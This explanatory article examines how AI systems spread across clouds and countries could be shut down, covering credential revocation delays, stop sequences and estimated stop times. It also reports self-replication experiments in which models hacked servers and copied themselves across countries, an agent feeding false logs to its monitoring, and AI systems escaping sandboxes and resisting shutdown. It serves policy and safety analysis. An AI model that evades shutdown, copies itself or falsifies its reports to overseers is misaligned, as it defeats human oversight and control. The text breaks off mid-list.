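# Shutting down AI systems that run across many clouds and countries

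## What a distributed AI deployment is and what stopping it involves

A distributed AI deployment is an AI system that runs as many copies at once in several data centres, often in several countries and under several owners. Shutting it down means stopping every copy, or cutting the copies off from the accounts and networks they act through. Whether anyone could shut down a whole deployment became a question of public policy in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sealed environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The legal scholar Oren Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the US Congress the same month. In this debate, a kill switch is any mechanism prepared in advance to halt or isolate a system quickly, at any level from software to electricity.

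Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, is an example of a large distributed deployment. In April 2026 Anthropic was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, was selling access through the three largest clouds (Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's), and had agreed with Amazon to expand in Asia and Europe. Claude also runs on three makes of chip, according to an Anthropic postmortem quoted by InfoQ (2025), and each make needs its own engineering. A stop procedure that works on one make may therefore need rewriting for another.

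### From the weights to the agent

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The hardware is mostly accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Loading the weights into the memory of one or more accelerators creates a running copy of the model, called a replica. A busy service runs many replicas at once, and any of them can usually answer any request.

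Where a request goes is a loose matter too. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* describes a setting under which a customer's request may run in any supported commercial region worldwide. Customers can choose a narrower setting: the European one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers six regions, in Sweden, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland and Germany. That European list stays fixed, but AWS adds regions to the global setting as it opens them, so an operator's list of places to stop can go out of date without the operator changing anything. (The operator is the organisation that runs a deployment and has authority over its accounts. It may or may not be the developer that trained the model.)

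Software called an orchestrator keeps the replicas running. In Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, the operator sets the number of replicas, and the software restarts those that fail, replaces those that disappear and moves work away from machines that become unavailable.

Cloud companies separate the control plane from the data plane. The control plane creates, changes and deletes resources, such as when it launches a virtual machine. The data plane does the work, and includes the virtual machine once it is running. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that engineers deliberately keep the data plane simpler, which makes it less likely to fail.

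An agent adds one more layer, a separate program that carries out the model's requests. When a model "sends an email", it only outputs a request, and the program sends the email using a credential for the mail account. A credential is a key, token or password that lets a program use an account or service. The agent's tools are whatever the program is allowed to call, such as a browser, a command line, a payment service or a cloud account. Perez concludes that because the program is ordinary software, revoking its credential or closing its account stops the action regardless of what the model produces. This seems right for every credential the operator knows about, but an agent with a command line and an internet connection may acquire others.

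### Why a stop order looks like a failure

Cloud engineers plan for the loss of machines, buildings and whole regions, and much of what they do to prepare also makes a system harder to shut down. In an exercise from the training company KodeKloud, for example, the student deletes one running unit by hand, and Kubernetes creates a replacement within seconds. Kubernetes compares the number of units running with the number declared, so it replaces a unit that was deliberately deleted just as it would one that crashed. Similarly, if one data centre is unplugged in a service that spans several, traffic moves to the sites that still respond.

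To stop units properly, the operator lowers the declared number, and Kubernetes ends the surplus without replacing them. That instruction has to go through the control plane, which cloud engineers expect to fail first. AWS's *Static stability* describes the principle that existing resources keep running when customers temporarily cannot create, modify or delete resources. A virtual machine can stay up, and even start again after a reboot, without the control plane. This is excellent design for a bank or a hospital, but it hinders an operator trying to end a runaway job during a control-plane outage.

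Changing credentials also depends on the control plane. AWS's *Appendix A* lists changing a password and attaching a new policy to a role among the control-plane actions of its identity service. An operator who loses the control plane, whether through an outage or an agent's interference, may therefore be unable to halt replicas or isolate them.

### Who holds which switch

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that switches exist at many levels, from chips to network connections, and that each level has its own "intervention owner", the party with technical control. That party need not be the developer. For a deployment of the kind described above, the main holders are these:

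| Holder | What it can do | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Withdraw the model from its own service; refuse a customer | Copies on partners' platforms; any weights outside its hands |
| Operator | Set the number of replicas to zero; revoke an agent's credentials | Anything outside the accounts it knows about |
| Cloud provider | Suspend an account; switch off machines in its own regions | Replicas on other clouds |
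| Colocation site (a building that rents space and power to other companies' machines) | Cut power or cabling to a rack or a hall | Replicas in every other building |
| Network carrier | Block addresses; drop a link | The computation itself; traffic over other links |
| Electricity utility | Cut the grid supply | Machines on batteries and generators |

Perez similarly concludes that, in agentic systems generally, the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. A developer may not even control when its own model is retired. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* says that where a partner such as Amazon runs the platform, the partner sets models' retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's own.

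The switches near the bottom of the table are blunt and less reliable than they look. A utility can seldom cut off just one customer's replicas in a shared building, and Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) calls the grid "at best a weak backstop" and cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on on-site power. Software offers finer control. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, MuleSoft sells a switch that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. The switch can block only the credentials within its reach.

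### Halting, isolating, throttling and deleting

People say "shut it down" of four quite different acts.

Halting a deployment means ending all computation by the replicas concerned. The weights stay on disk and can be loaded again. Perez observes that a halted agent also leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, and that someone has to close each of these.

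Isolating a deployment means leaving its replicas running but cutting off their network access, tools and credentials. Investigators may prefer this because a running replica still holds evidence in its memory. In Perez's slightly different terms, a "hard stop" revokes a system's identity and authorisations and a "soft stop" withdraws its permissions or tools, but either can leave the model running.

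Throttling limits how many requests or actions the system can handle in a given time, so everything keeps running, but more slowly. It is the least disruptive option and suits cases where a problem is suspected but not confirmed.

Deleting a model means erasing its weights. Deletion alone does not immediately stop a running replica, which has already loaded the weights into memory and no longer needs the copy on disk. It also leaves copies elsewhere intact. After a halt, deleting the weights helps prevent a restart.

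Cloud vendors already document some shutdown procedures. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, looks for procedures to limit a customer's rate of use, suspend the customer, retire a model version and, in a catastrophe, shut down the platform. It finds that four vendors offer these in part. The retirement procedures it describes at Amazon, OpenAI and Google come from ordinary product management and give customers notice and time to migrate. They show that vendors can withdraw a model in an orderly way, but not that they can withdraw one in ten minutes.

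### The seven steps of a shutdown

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. When a deployment is spread over many sites, most of the difficulty is in the last step, so it helps to divide that step further.

1. Detect: a person or a monitoring program notices that the system is misbehaving.
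2. Decide: someone with authority, or a rule that person set in advance, orders a stop.
3. Find: responders locate every replica, account and machine involved.
4. Reach: the order arrives at a working control for each of them, and the control accepts it as genuine.
5. Stop: computation ends, or the connections close.
6. Verify: someone checks, by means that do not rely on the system's own reports, that nothing is left.
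7. Keep stopped: no orchestrator, backup, scheduled task or customer starts it again.

The steps run in series, so the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each step. If each of the seven steps worked 95 per cent of the time, and failures were independent, all seven would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic. Sienicki and Sienicki note that seemingly separate safeguards can fail together when they share communications or infrastructure. A company that runs its monitoring, alerts and stop commands from one cloud account has this weakness.

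The number of replicas also matters. A stop that works on 99.9 per cent of 10,000 replicas leaves ten running. That is a nuisance if they are copies of a customer-service chatbot, but if the system is an agent that can start new replicas, one remaining copy may be enough to restart the deployment.

The early steps fail for human reasons as often as technical ones. Perez cites aviation, where rules require pilots to abandon an unstable landing approach. Pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of cases, even though the rule is clear and the controls work. The fourth step can also fail in the opposite way, when a control responds to the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's.

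Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 kept for analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agentic systems and legal authority for informational and economic harms. Reported incidents are not a random sample, and few involve anything as large as a multi-cloud deployment, so the figures are better evidence of which step tends to be missing than of the odds of a stop in a serious emergency.

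### Three cases

How hard the seven steps are depends mainly on where the replicas are and who controls the machines.

In case A, all replicas are in accounts the operator knows about, and the operator is willing to act. The operator can find them by reading an inventory. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, whom Hall interviewed for *What even is an AI kill switch?*, calls a local cutoff "technically trivial". Something similar happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The withdrawal worked, but it was far broader than the order, and the models were not resisting.

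In case B, the system also uses accounts or machines that the operator does not know about, such as a cloud account an agent has opened or a server it has broken into. Even a willing operator can then stop only part of the system, so the work shifts to the third step. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests tracing a rogue system by its internet address, and expresses the hope that it will have reached only a few data centres that are easy to locate. The paper also says that the search could prove "effectively impossible".

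In case C, the weights run on hardware the operator has no right to control, perhaps because someone stole the weights or the developer published them. Finding the machines is therefore no longer enough, and a provider, a court or a foreign government has to act. According to the same paper, a shutdown would probably be much harder still if the weights had spread across personal computers.

An incident can begin as case A and become B or C while people are still deciding what to do.

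### Four views

Vermeer takes the most relaxed position, that the kind of local controls that operators and clouds already have could be enough for the incidents seen so far. A second group thinks nobody can count on stopping a system once it has spread beyond known accounts. Vermeer nearly agrees with them on this, calling a global shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do". Perez and the campaign group ControlAI want the means of stopping a system built in beforehand. Perez favors binding legal duties, while ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes an international switch with regular drills. Opponents of a mandate believe it would do more harm than good. They argue that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world, a risk McEachran raises in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), and that a government could use the power to cut off other countries. Lawfare describes this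 worry in Europe about American technology.

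## The view that existing cloud controls are enough

Vermeer, the RAND researcher, is confident in local controls because every model runs on physical machines. He told Hall that whoever controls the servers can cut their power or unplug a network cable, and that existing cybersecurity tools could contain a system as long as defenders know where it is running. A critic of the AI Kill Switch Act on the technology forum Hacker News makes a similar argument. The bill would require companies to be able to stop serving a model, cut off its users and throttle its computing power, and the critic says companies already do all three to run their own services. The critic is anonymous, but anyone can check the argument against the cloud companies' documentation, and it mostly holds up for accounts the operator knows about.

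### Scarce hardware and few suppliers

This view depends on frontier models needing hardware that only a few companies supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes computing power as easier to control than data or algorithms, because large training runs draw a lot of electricity and governments can restrict access to advanced chips. Deployments are less easily controlled this way, since running one replica takes far less hardware than training the model. Still, Ansari's *Beyond Training* notes that the largest models have usually needed clusters of tightly connected accelerators just to answer requests.

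*Beyond Training* covers four vendors that serve frontier models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Bedrock and Vertex AI also serve models that other companies developed. Thousands of businesses reach frontier models through these vendors, and all four routinely limit their customers' usage. Anthropic, for example, allows customers on its lowest tier 50 requests a minute and those on its fourth tier 4,000. A vendor can lower such a quota without installing anything. Under Anthropic's usage policy, its Safeguards Team can also throttle a customer, then suspend the account, and then terminate it. This procedure shows that a vendor can suspend a customer, but not how fast.

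The clearest test of a full withdrawal was Anthropic's removal of two models, Mythos and Fable, after the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls the result a de facto global shutdown. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, more than 80 security leaders then objected that the shutdown had taken tools away from people defending computer systems. Their objection implies that the models were no longer available, though neither model was resisting the shutdown.

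### A stop sequence for known accounts

Stopping a deployment takes a series of commands, and software that is still running can undo a command given too early. The order below follows from how orchestrators and cloud permissions work. An operator would run the commands in this order at every provider at the same time.

1. Freeze the autoscalers and deployment automation. An autoscaler is a program that adds machines when demand rises, and it may replace terminated replicas just as an orchestrator does. Deployment tools that restore a saved configuration could also reverse the changes made in later steps.

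2. Deny new launches. An agent with a cloud credential can start machines by itself, so freezing the autoscaler is not enough. An organisation-wide rule against creating machines, accounts and keys closes this route. The rule has to exempt the responders, or they will lock themselves out. The procedure in AWS's *Revoke user access* assumes that the customer wrote a deny-all rule before the emergency, and AWS recommends automating every step.

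3. Revoke sessions and keys. The ban on launches still lets existing sessions read data or send messages. On AWS, responders can revoke all active sessions for a role, which is a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily. But according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, this covers only sessions that begin up to about 30 seconds after the command. A program that can still take on the role a minute later gets a new session that works, so responders have to block new sessions too.

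4. Cut outbound traffic. Revocation takes minutes to spread, and it does not affect credentials for services outside the cloud, such as an email account. Blocking outbound connections covers both gaps. Responders need to keep their own management connection open.

5. Terminate the replicas. By this stage nothing in the known accounts should be able to replace them. Termination wipes a replica's memory, so responders first copy the memory of a few replicas or leave a few running in isolation.

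6. Lock the weights. Responders block access to the file and its backups so that nobody can load the model again. Running replicas do not need the file, which is why this step can usually wait. If the agent may be copying the weights out, responders should do it at the same time as they cut the traffic.

7. Preserve the evidence. Logs and disk images go to an account that the agent could never reach. Google Cloud tells customers to check whether anyone created new keys or user accounts during the incident. If someone did, the responders have to go back to step 3.

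8. Verify from billing and network records. Ansari explains that cloud providers already record chip-hours, accelerator types, power draw and network use, partly for billing and fraud detection. Responders can read these without relying on anything the model reports. If accelerator use in an account has not dropped to zero, something is still running. Each provider's records cover only its own machines, so the operator has to collect them from every provider.

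Some companies sell parts of this sequence as a product. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, for example, covers most of step 3 and some of step 5. Axios quotes the company as promising that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". This is the vendor's own claim, and it would be more convincing with results from an outside team that had tried to evade the switch. TechTarget reports that some companies already ask AI vendors for such controls in contracts, without being legally required to. Supporters of the view can take this as a sign that the market is solving the problem, but it also suggests that some customers do not think the standard controls are enough.

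### Why revoked credentials keep working

A program that logs in to a cloud receives a token, a temporary credential that it sends with each request. An operator can make the token useless sooner if the cloud checks permissions again when the program uses it.

Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, often does not recheck an account after issuing it a token. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that the service receiving a token usually verifies its signature and reads the permissions and expiry time from the token itself, without contacting Entra ID. If an administrator disables the account, the service can therefore keep accepting the token until it expires, which by default is one hour after it was issued.

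Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, in which events such as disabling an account directly trigger revocation. Because revocation no longer depends on expiry, tokens under this system can last up to 28 hours, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the remedy covers programs only when they send requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its own services. It also excludes managed identities, the credentials that Microsoft's Azure cloud supplies to programs running on it.

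Managed identities can be the slowest to revoke. Azure caches their tokens for around 24 hours, and Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* warns that customers cannot force an early refresh. Removing an agent from the group that gives it permissions may therefore have no effect for hours. Microsoft recommends attaching permissions directly to the identity when changes need to take effect quickly. An answer on Microsoft Q&A says ordinary role changes take up to ten minutes.

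AWS role sessions last one hour by default and up to 12 hours, according to the AWS security blog, and some other temporary credentials last up to 36 hours. Customers cannot revoke a temporary credential once AWS has issued it, according to *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, but AWS checks the credential's permissions each time a program uses it. If an operator denies all permissions, the credential stays valid but the agent can't do anything with it. *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says the change may not take effect for a few minutes. It also lists exceptions that responders could easily miss in a hurry. For example, a storage bucket can have its own rule admitting the agent, and responders then have to add an explicit denial for that bucket.

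Google Cloud also has tokens that customers cannot revoke. A token for a service account, which is an identity for a program, lasts up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has extended the limit. Responders can still block it by disabling the account or adding a rule that denies it access. Google Cloud advises them to wait until the token expires before re-enabling the account, since a stolen token would otherwise start working again.

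Even a denial takes time to take effect across Google's systems. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* lists a typical delay of two minutes for a policy change, and possibly seven minutes or more. Changes to a group's membership can take hours, and removing a member is generally slower than adding one, so an emergency rule should name the agent's identity directly rather than a group it belongs to. Deleted keys can also keep working for a time. Daily Security Review's *Deleted Google API Keys Stay Active for Up to 23 Minutes* reports that Google's older API keys can work for up to 23 minutes after deletion, compared with about one minute for newer Gemini keys and five seconds for service account keys.

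### How long a stop could take

These delays can be combined into an estimate:

worst-case stop time = detection + decision + the slowest site's (delivery + remaining token life + shutdown time)

Delivery is the time a command takes to spread through a provider's systems. Remaining token life is how long the agent's credentials keep working after that. It is zero if the responders have denied the agent's permissions and the provider checks permissions on every request. Shutdown time is how long the machines take to stop. The sites work in parallel, so only the slowest one affects the total.

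Suppose a deployment runs on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, detection takes 10 minutes, the decision takes 30, and machines at every site take 5 minutes to stop. Thirty minutes is the limit OpenAI has adopted for decisions since the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios, its responders must pause flagged activity unless they identify a false alarm within that time. Delivery takes 5 minutes for AWS (an interpretation of "a few minutes"), 7 for Google Cloud and 10 for Azure.

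A prepared operator denies permissions directly to each agent's identity. An unprepared operator cuts off new credentials on AWS and Google Cloud and waits an hour for the old ones to expire, and on Azure removes the agent from a group and waits for the 24-hour cache to clear.

| Provider | Delivery | Token life if prepared | Site total if prepared | Token life if unprepared | Site total if unprepared |
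|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 5 min | 0 | 10 min | 60 min | 70 min |
| Google Cloud | 7 min | 0 | 12 min | 60 min | 72 min |
| Azure | 10 min | 0 | 15 min | 1,440 min | 1,455 min |

The prepared operator needs 10 + 30 + 15 = 55 minutes. The unprepared one needs 10 + 30 + 1,455 = 1,495 minutes, or almost 25 hours. Both use the same clouds and products, and nearly all of the difference comes from how each operator set up permissions on Azure. Shortening token lifetimes on AWS and Google Cloud would not help the unprepared operator.

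The 25-hour figure is too high for some incidents. A terminated replica cannot use its token, so an operator who switches off the machines may finish much sooner. The token's full lifetime matters when the operator wants to isolate the replicas but leave them running, or when the agent has copied its token to another machine. But 55 minutes is not a guaranteed maximum. Google says its delays can exceed seven minutes, and the formula holds only if every provider's control plane is working.

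The prepared operator's staff take 40 of the 55 minutes to detect the problem and decide what to do, so faster cloud controls could save 15 minutes at most. OpenAI says it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove most of the decision time. Until such procedures exist, the decision may take longer than any rule allows. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use even a simple kill switch, because shutting down a system loses them money and competitive position. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, whom Hall also interviewed, thinks a kill switch is hopeless unless the company has decided in advance how it will respond.

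### When another company serves the model

A developer that sells its model through Bedrock or Vertex AI shares the power to cut off access with Amazon or Google. Amazon controls access to Bedrock through the same accounts and roles it uses across AWS. Google requires customers to accept extra terms before using certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos and Fable, and *Beyond Training* notes that these terms include procedures for revoking consent. Google also runs its own filter, separate from Anthropic's, to detect suspected child abuse images among the pictures customers send to Anthropic's models.

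The platform can cut off a customer or a model directly. A developer would normally have to ask the platform to do it, because the customer's account is with Amazon or Google. If Claude misbehaved on three clouds at once, Anthropic would need working contacts and an agreed procedure at each.

*Beyond Training* also gives the most detailed assessment of how far these platform controls can be trusted. Ansari classifies twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and rates fifteen of them as "currently deployable", including an off-switch made up of the vendors' shutdown procedures. The rating means only that a major vendor already sells the underlying technology, so a mechanism with this rating may still be incomplete. None of the vendor procedures he lists for the off-switch covers shutting down an entire platform.

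Ansari then considers whether each mechanism would stop developers, deployers, users and people who retrain a model, each at three levels of capability. He judges thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a low-capability user, but none adequate against a state that deploys a model on its own machines, because such a state does not need the vendors' platforms. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

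None of Ansari's adversaries is an AI system acting on its own. The closest case is probably a model that someone has retrained to ignore its safeguards, since in both cases the operator cannot rely on the model to behave well. Ansari finds that controls built into the retrained model fail, but controls outside it, such as account suspension and rate limits, can still work as long as the adversary does not also control the platform. This supports Vermeer's position for case A, where every replica is in a known account.

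### Beyond the known accounts

In case B, where part of the system is outside the known accounts, the stop sequence can still take away the agent's machines and credentials inside those accounts. It does not affect a server the agent has rented elsewhere until someone identifies that server and persuades its provider to act. Suspending one account may not be enough either, because Ansari warns that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others, possibly in different countries. An agent with money and stolen identities could try the same thing.

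Defenders of existing controls do not claim that these controls cover case C, in which the weights run on hardware outside the operator's control. The critic on Hacker News concedes that cloud controls do not reach open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The hardware premise is also getting weaker. According to *Beyond Training*, developers can now compress capable models to run on consumer machines, and networks such as Petals split each request among computers with many owners. Cloud companies cannot stop a model on those computers by suspending an account.

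## The view that a spreading system cannot be reliably stopped

People who hold this view argue that if a system can reach new machines by itself and has spread beyond the accounts its operator knows about, nobody can be sure of having stopped all of it. They accept that someone can switch off any given computer, but they think the surviving copies may soon replace the lost ones.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

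The essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, began as an answer to officials at the British Foreign Office, who had asked its author that question. The author calls the problem "un-unpluggability" and lists six properties that contribute to it:

- Rapidity: the system gains power faster than people can react, even if they have a working switch.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to notice how powerful the system has become, or what harm it is heading towards.
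- Robustness: the system has no single point of failure, so responders have to find and stop many parts.
- Dependence: people rely on the system, so a shutdown would hurt them and they have a reason to oppose it.
- Defence: the system can protect itself, for example through cyberattacks, propaganda or legal rights.
- Expansionism: the system copies itself or grows, which often brings the other properties with it.

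The author thinks that enough of any one property could make a system very hard to stop. Developers already have business reasons to build in rapidity, robustness and dependence. For example, a service that runs on three clouds so that customers never notice an outage is robust in this sense. The other three properties are more likely to come from mistakes, malice or the system's own behaviour. Expansionism worries the author most, because people usually stop something from spreading by removing the resources it needs, and the internet offers a very large number of computers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites research in which AI systems resisted shutdown, but a system could be hard to stop even without that tendency.

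### Six rungs and how each could fail

The essay gives reasons for worry but does not describe how an emergency would unfold. Colgan and colleagues at Brown University come closer by setting out six escalating responses, the last of which is the most costly and least precise.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, operator | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
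| 2 | Disconnect the system voluntarily; revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Company running the data centre | The company is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
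| 5 | Compel network companies to disconnect the site | Carriers, internet exchanges, colocation site | Many private companies have to act, one missed path matters, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues argue that the six rungs would not fail independently, because a capable system could cause several of the failures. If they were independent and each rung failed half the time, all six would fail less than 2 per cent of the time. But a capable system might deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, compromise the computers that carry the order, or send out false monitoring data so that nobody sees a reason to act. An adversarial system would try to cause all of these failures at once. This is the best argument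 in the paper, and it applies equally to the seven steps of a shutdown described earlier.

In the example, a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to switch off the retrained agent, so rung 3 fails. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them, so rung 2 fails too. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows none of this because the agent supplies it with false logs.

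The agent in this example is only moderately capable, and its hardware is in a known building. Once someone discovers the break-ins, the colocation company could cut power to the machines, if responders can reach the company and it is willing to cut off a paying customer. If it refuses, responders would have to go to court. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), which reports on the Brown paper, that process could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that cannot re-establish themselves quickly. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, they think cutting the power is unlikely to work.

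### Two calculations

Suppose a system runs at 40 sites and responders have a 99 per cent chance of stopping it at each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping it everywhere is 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent, so at least one site would keep running about a third of the time. To be 99 per cent sure of a complete stop, responders would need a failure rate of about one in 4,000 at each site.

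The result depends heavily on failures at different sites being independent. If one shared fault, such as a broken command channel, caused every failure, there would be a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 40 sites and a 1 per cent chance of stopping none. The result also assumes a single attempt. If responders could try again at the sites they missed, with the same 99 per cent chance, the overall figure would rise from 67 to 99.6 per cent. They can try as many times as they need if the system stays where it is. But the calculation covers only listed sites, and if the system also runs at a forty-first site that nobody knows about, the chance of a complete stop is zero.

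A second calculation is for a spreading system. If the number of copies doubles every 12 hours, 1,000 copies become 4,000 in a day, so responders have to remove more than 75 per cent of them each day for the number to fall. If they remove 70 per cent a day, the number still grows by a fifth daily, while at 80 per cent it shrinks by a fifth daily and takes about a month to go from 1,000 copies to one.

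Whether responders can stop the spread depends mostly on the doubling time. If copies double every T hours, responders have to remove more than a share 1 − 2^(−24/T) of them each day. That share is 50 per cent if copies double daily but only 9 per cent if they double weekly, so slowing the spread can help as much as removing copies faster. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests several ways to slow it, including identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms, and searching for security holes before an agent finds them.

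The calculation also assumes an endless supply of suitable machines, which exaggerates the problem, since real growth slows as the supply runs out. But it understates the problem by treating all copies as equally easy to find. Responders will probably find the easy ones first and then remove a smaller share each day.

### How far models can copy themselves

The 12-hour figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured a doubling time for an AI system spreading in the wild. The most direct evidence on copying comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a model on it. Excluding runs in which it refused, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33 per cent of runs, using a single A100 data-centre accelerator.

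Newer models did much better than older ones. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4. These closed models could not copy their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. The experiments date from May 2026 or earlier, and current models would probably score higher.

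Air and colleagues also started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes with no human help, or about 54 minutes a copy. This is far quicker than one doubling every 12 hours, but 54 minutes should not be used in the formula because the test conditions made copying easier. The researchers had given each machine the right hardware and a deliberate, easily exploited security flaw, with no other defences, and the agent did not have to search the internet for its next target. In separate repeated trials with a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent for the first copy to 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third.

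The experiments show that a model can copy itself across countries when conditions are favourable, but not how often it would find such conditions or whether it would try without instructions. In some runs, the agent downloaded the model's weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine. This matters for shutdown because responders could remove every running copy of a model with public weights, and the weights would still be available to download.

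Despite these results, Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

A spreading system might also evolve, with the copies that are hardest to find surviving to make more. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this for now. Its experiments showed that tiny models can already replicate and evolve into narrow specialists. But models that replicate by copying their weights do best when they copy accurately, because random changes tend to break them. The paper concludes that lineages of language models competing for computing power and energy are "still far off". If that is right, the copies would be much alike, and a method that detects one might detect many. Even without evolution, an agent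 could still rewrite its own tools or change its behaviour on purpose.

### The reply that large models need rare hardware

Defenders of existing controls reply that a large model can run in few places. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone, so each copy would require at least thirteen 80-gigabyte accelerators with fast links between them. Sending the file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours. Most suitable machines are in data centres whose owners meter their use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* largely accepts this point, and describes shutdown as technically fairly straightforward while a system is confined to data centres.

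Colgan and colleagues answer that the places that could host a replica are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained the model. A further answer, suggested by the Palisade results, is that a large model can install a smaller one instead of copying itself, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. The Qwen model it installed ran on two accelerators in the experiments, though a model that small would be less capable and probably worse at spreading.

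The hardware reply therefore seems right for the largest models but much weaker for small ones, which are improving. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13 per cent of runs.

### Effects that outlast the model

Even a complete halt may not end the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki treat an initial failure and its spread into wider consequences as needing separate explanations. Stopping the model deals with the source, but other people's computers and businesses may still be acting on what it did.

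The scheduled jobs that a halted agent leaves behind are ordinary programs that can delete files or send data every night without the model. Credentials that the agent created also keep working for anyone who holds them. In the Brown example, each of the few hundred organisations would have to search its own systems for them, since no full list exists. The agent may also have placed orders for goods, payments, share trades or work by contractors. The people receiving these orders have no reason to think anything is wrong and will carry them out unless someone tells them to stop, and some orders cannot be reversed afterwards.

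These leftovers are easier to deal with than a running agent because they do not adapt to the responders. But cleaning them up could take far longer than the shutdown, and most of that work would remain even if responders stopped every replica at once.

### Three last resorts

If a dangerous system spread around the world, a government might consider much more drastic measures. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed that the AI threatened human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the US government.

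The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Nuclear warheads explode high above the ground, and the resulting pulse sends damaging voltages through electronics below. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 of them to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would protect much of the equipment inside. A windowless one with metal siding, for example, cuts the field to a tenth. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without trying it. The pulse might also do more damage to the power and communications that people need than to the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike. He concludes that a pulse attack may not be a viable option.

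Vermeer then considers shutting down the global internet, and looks at three ways to do it:

- Withdraw the routes that tell networks where to send traffic. The government would need control of nearly all the largest backbone companies at the same moment, and many of them are outside the United States.
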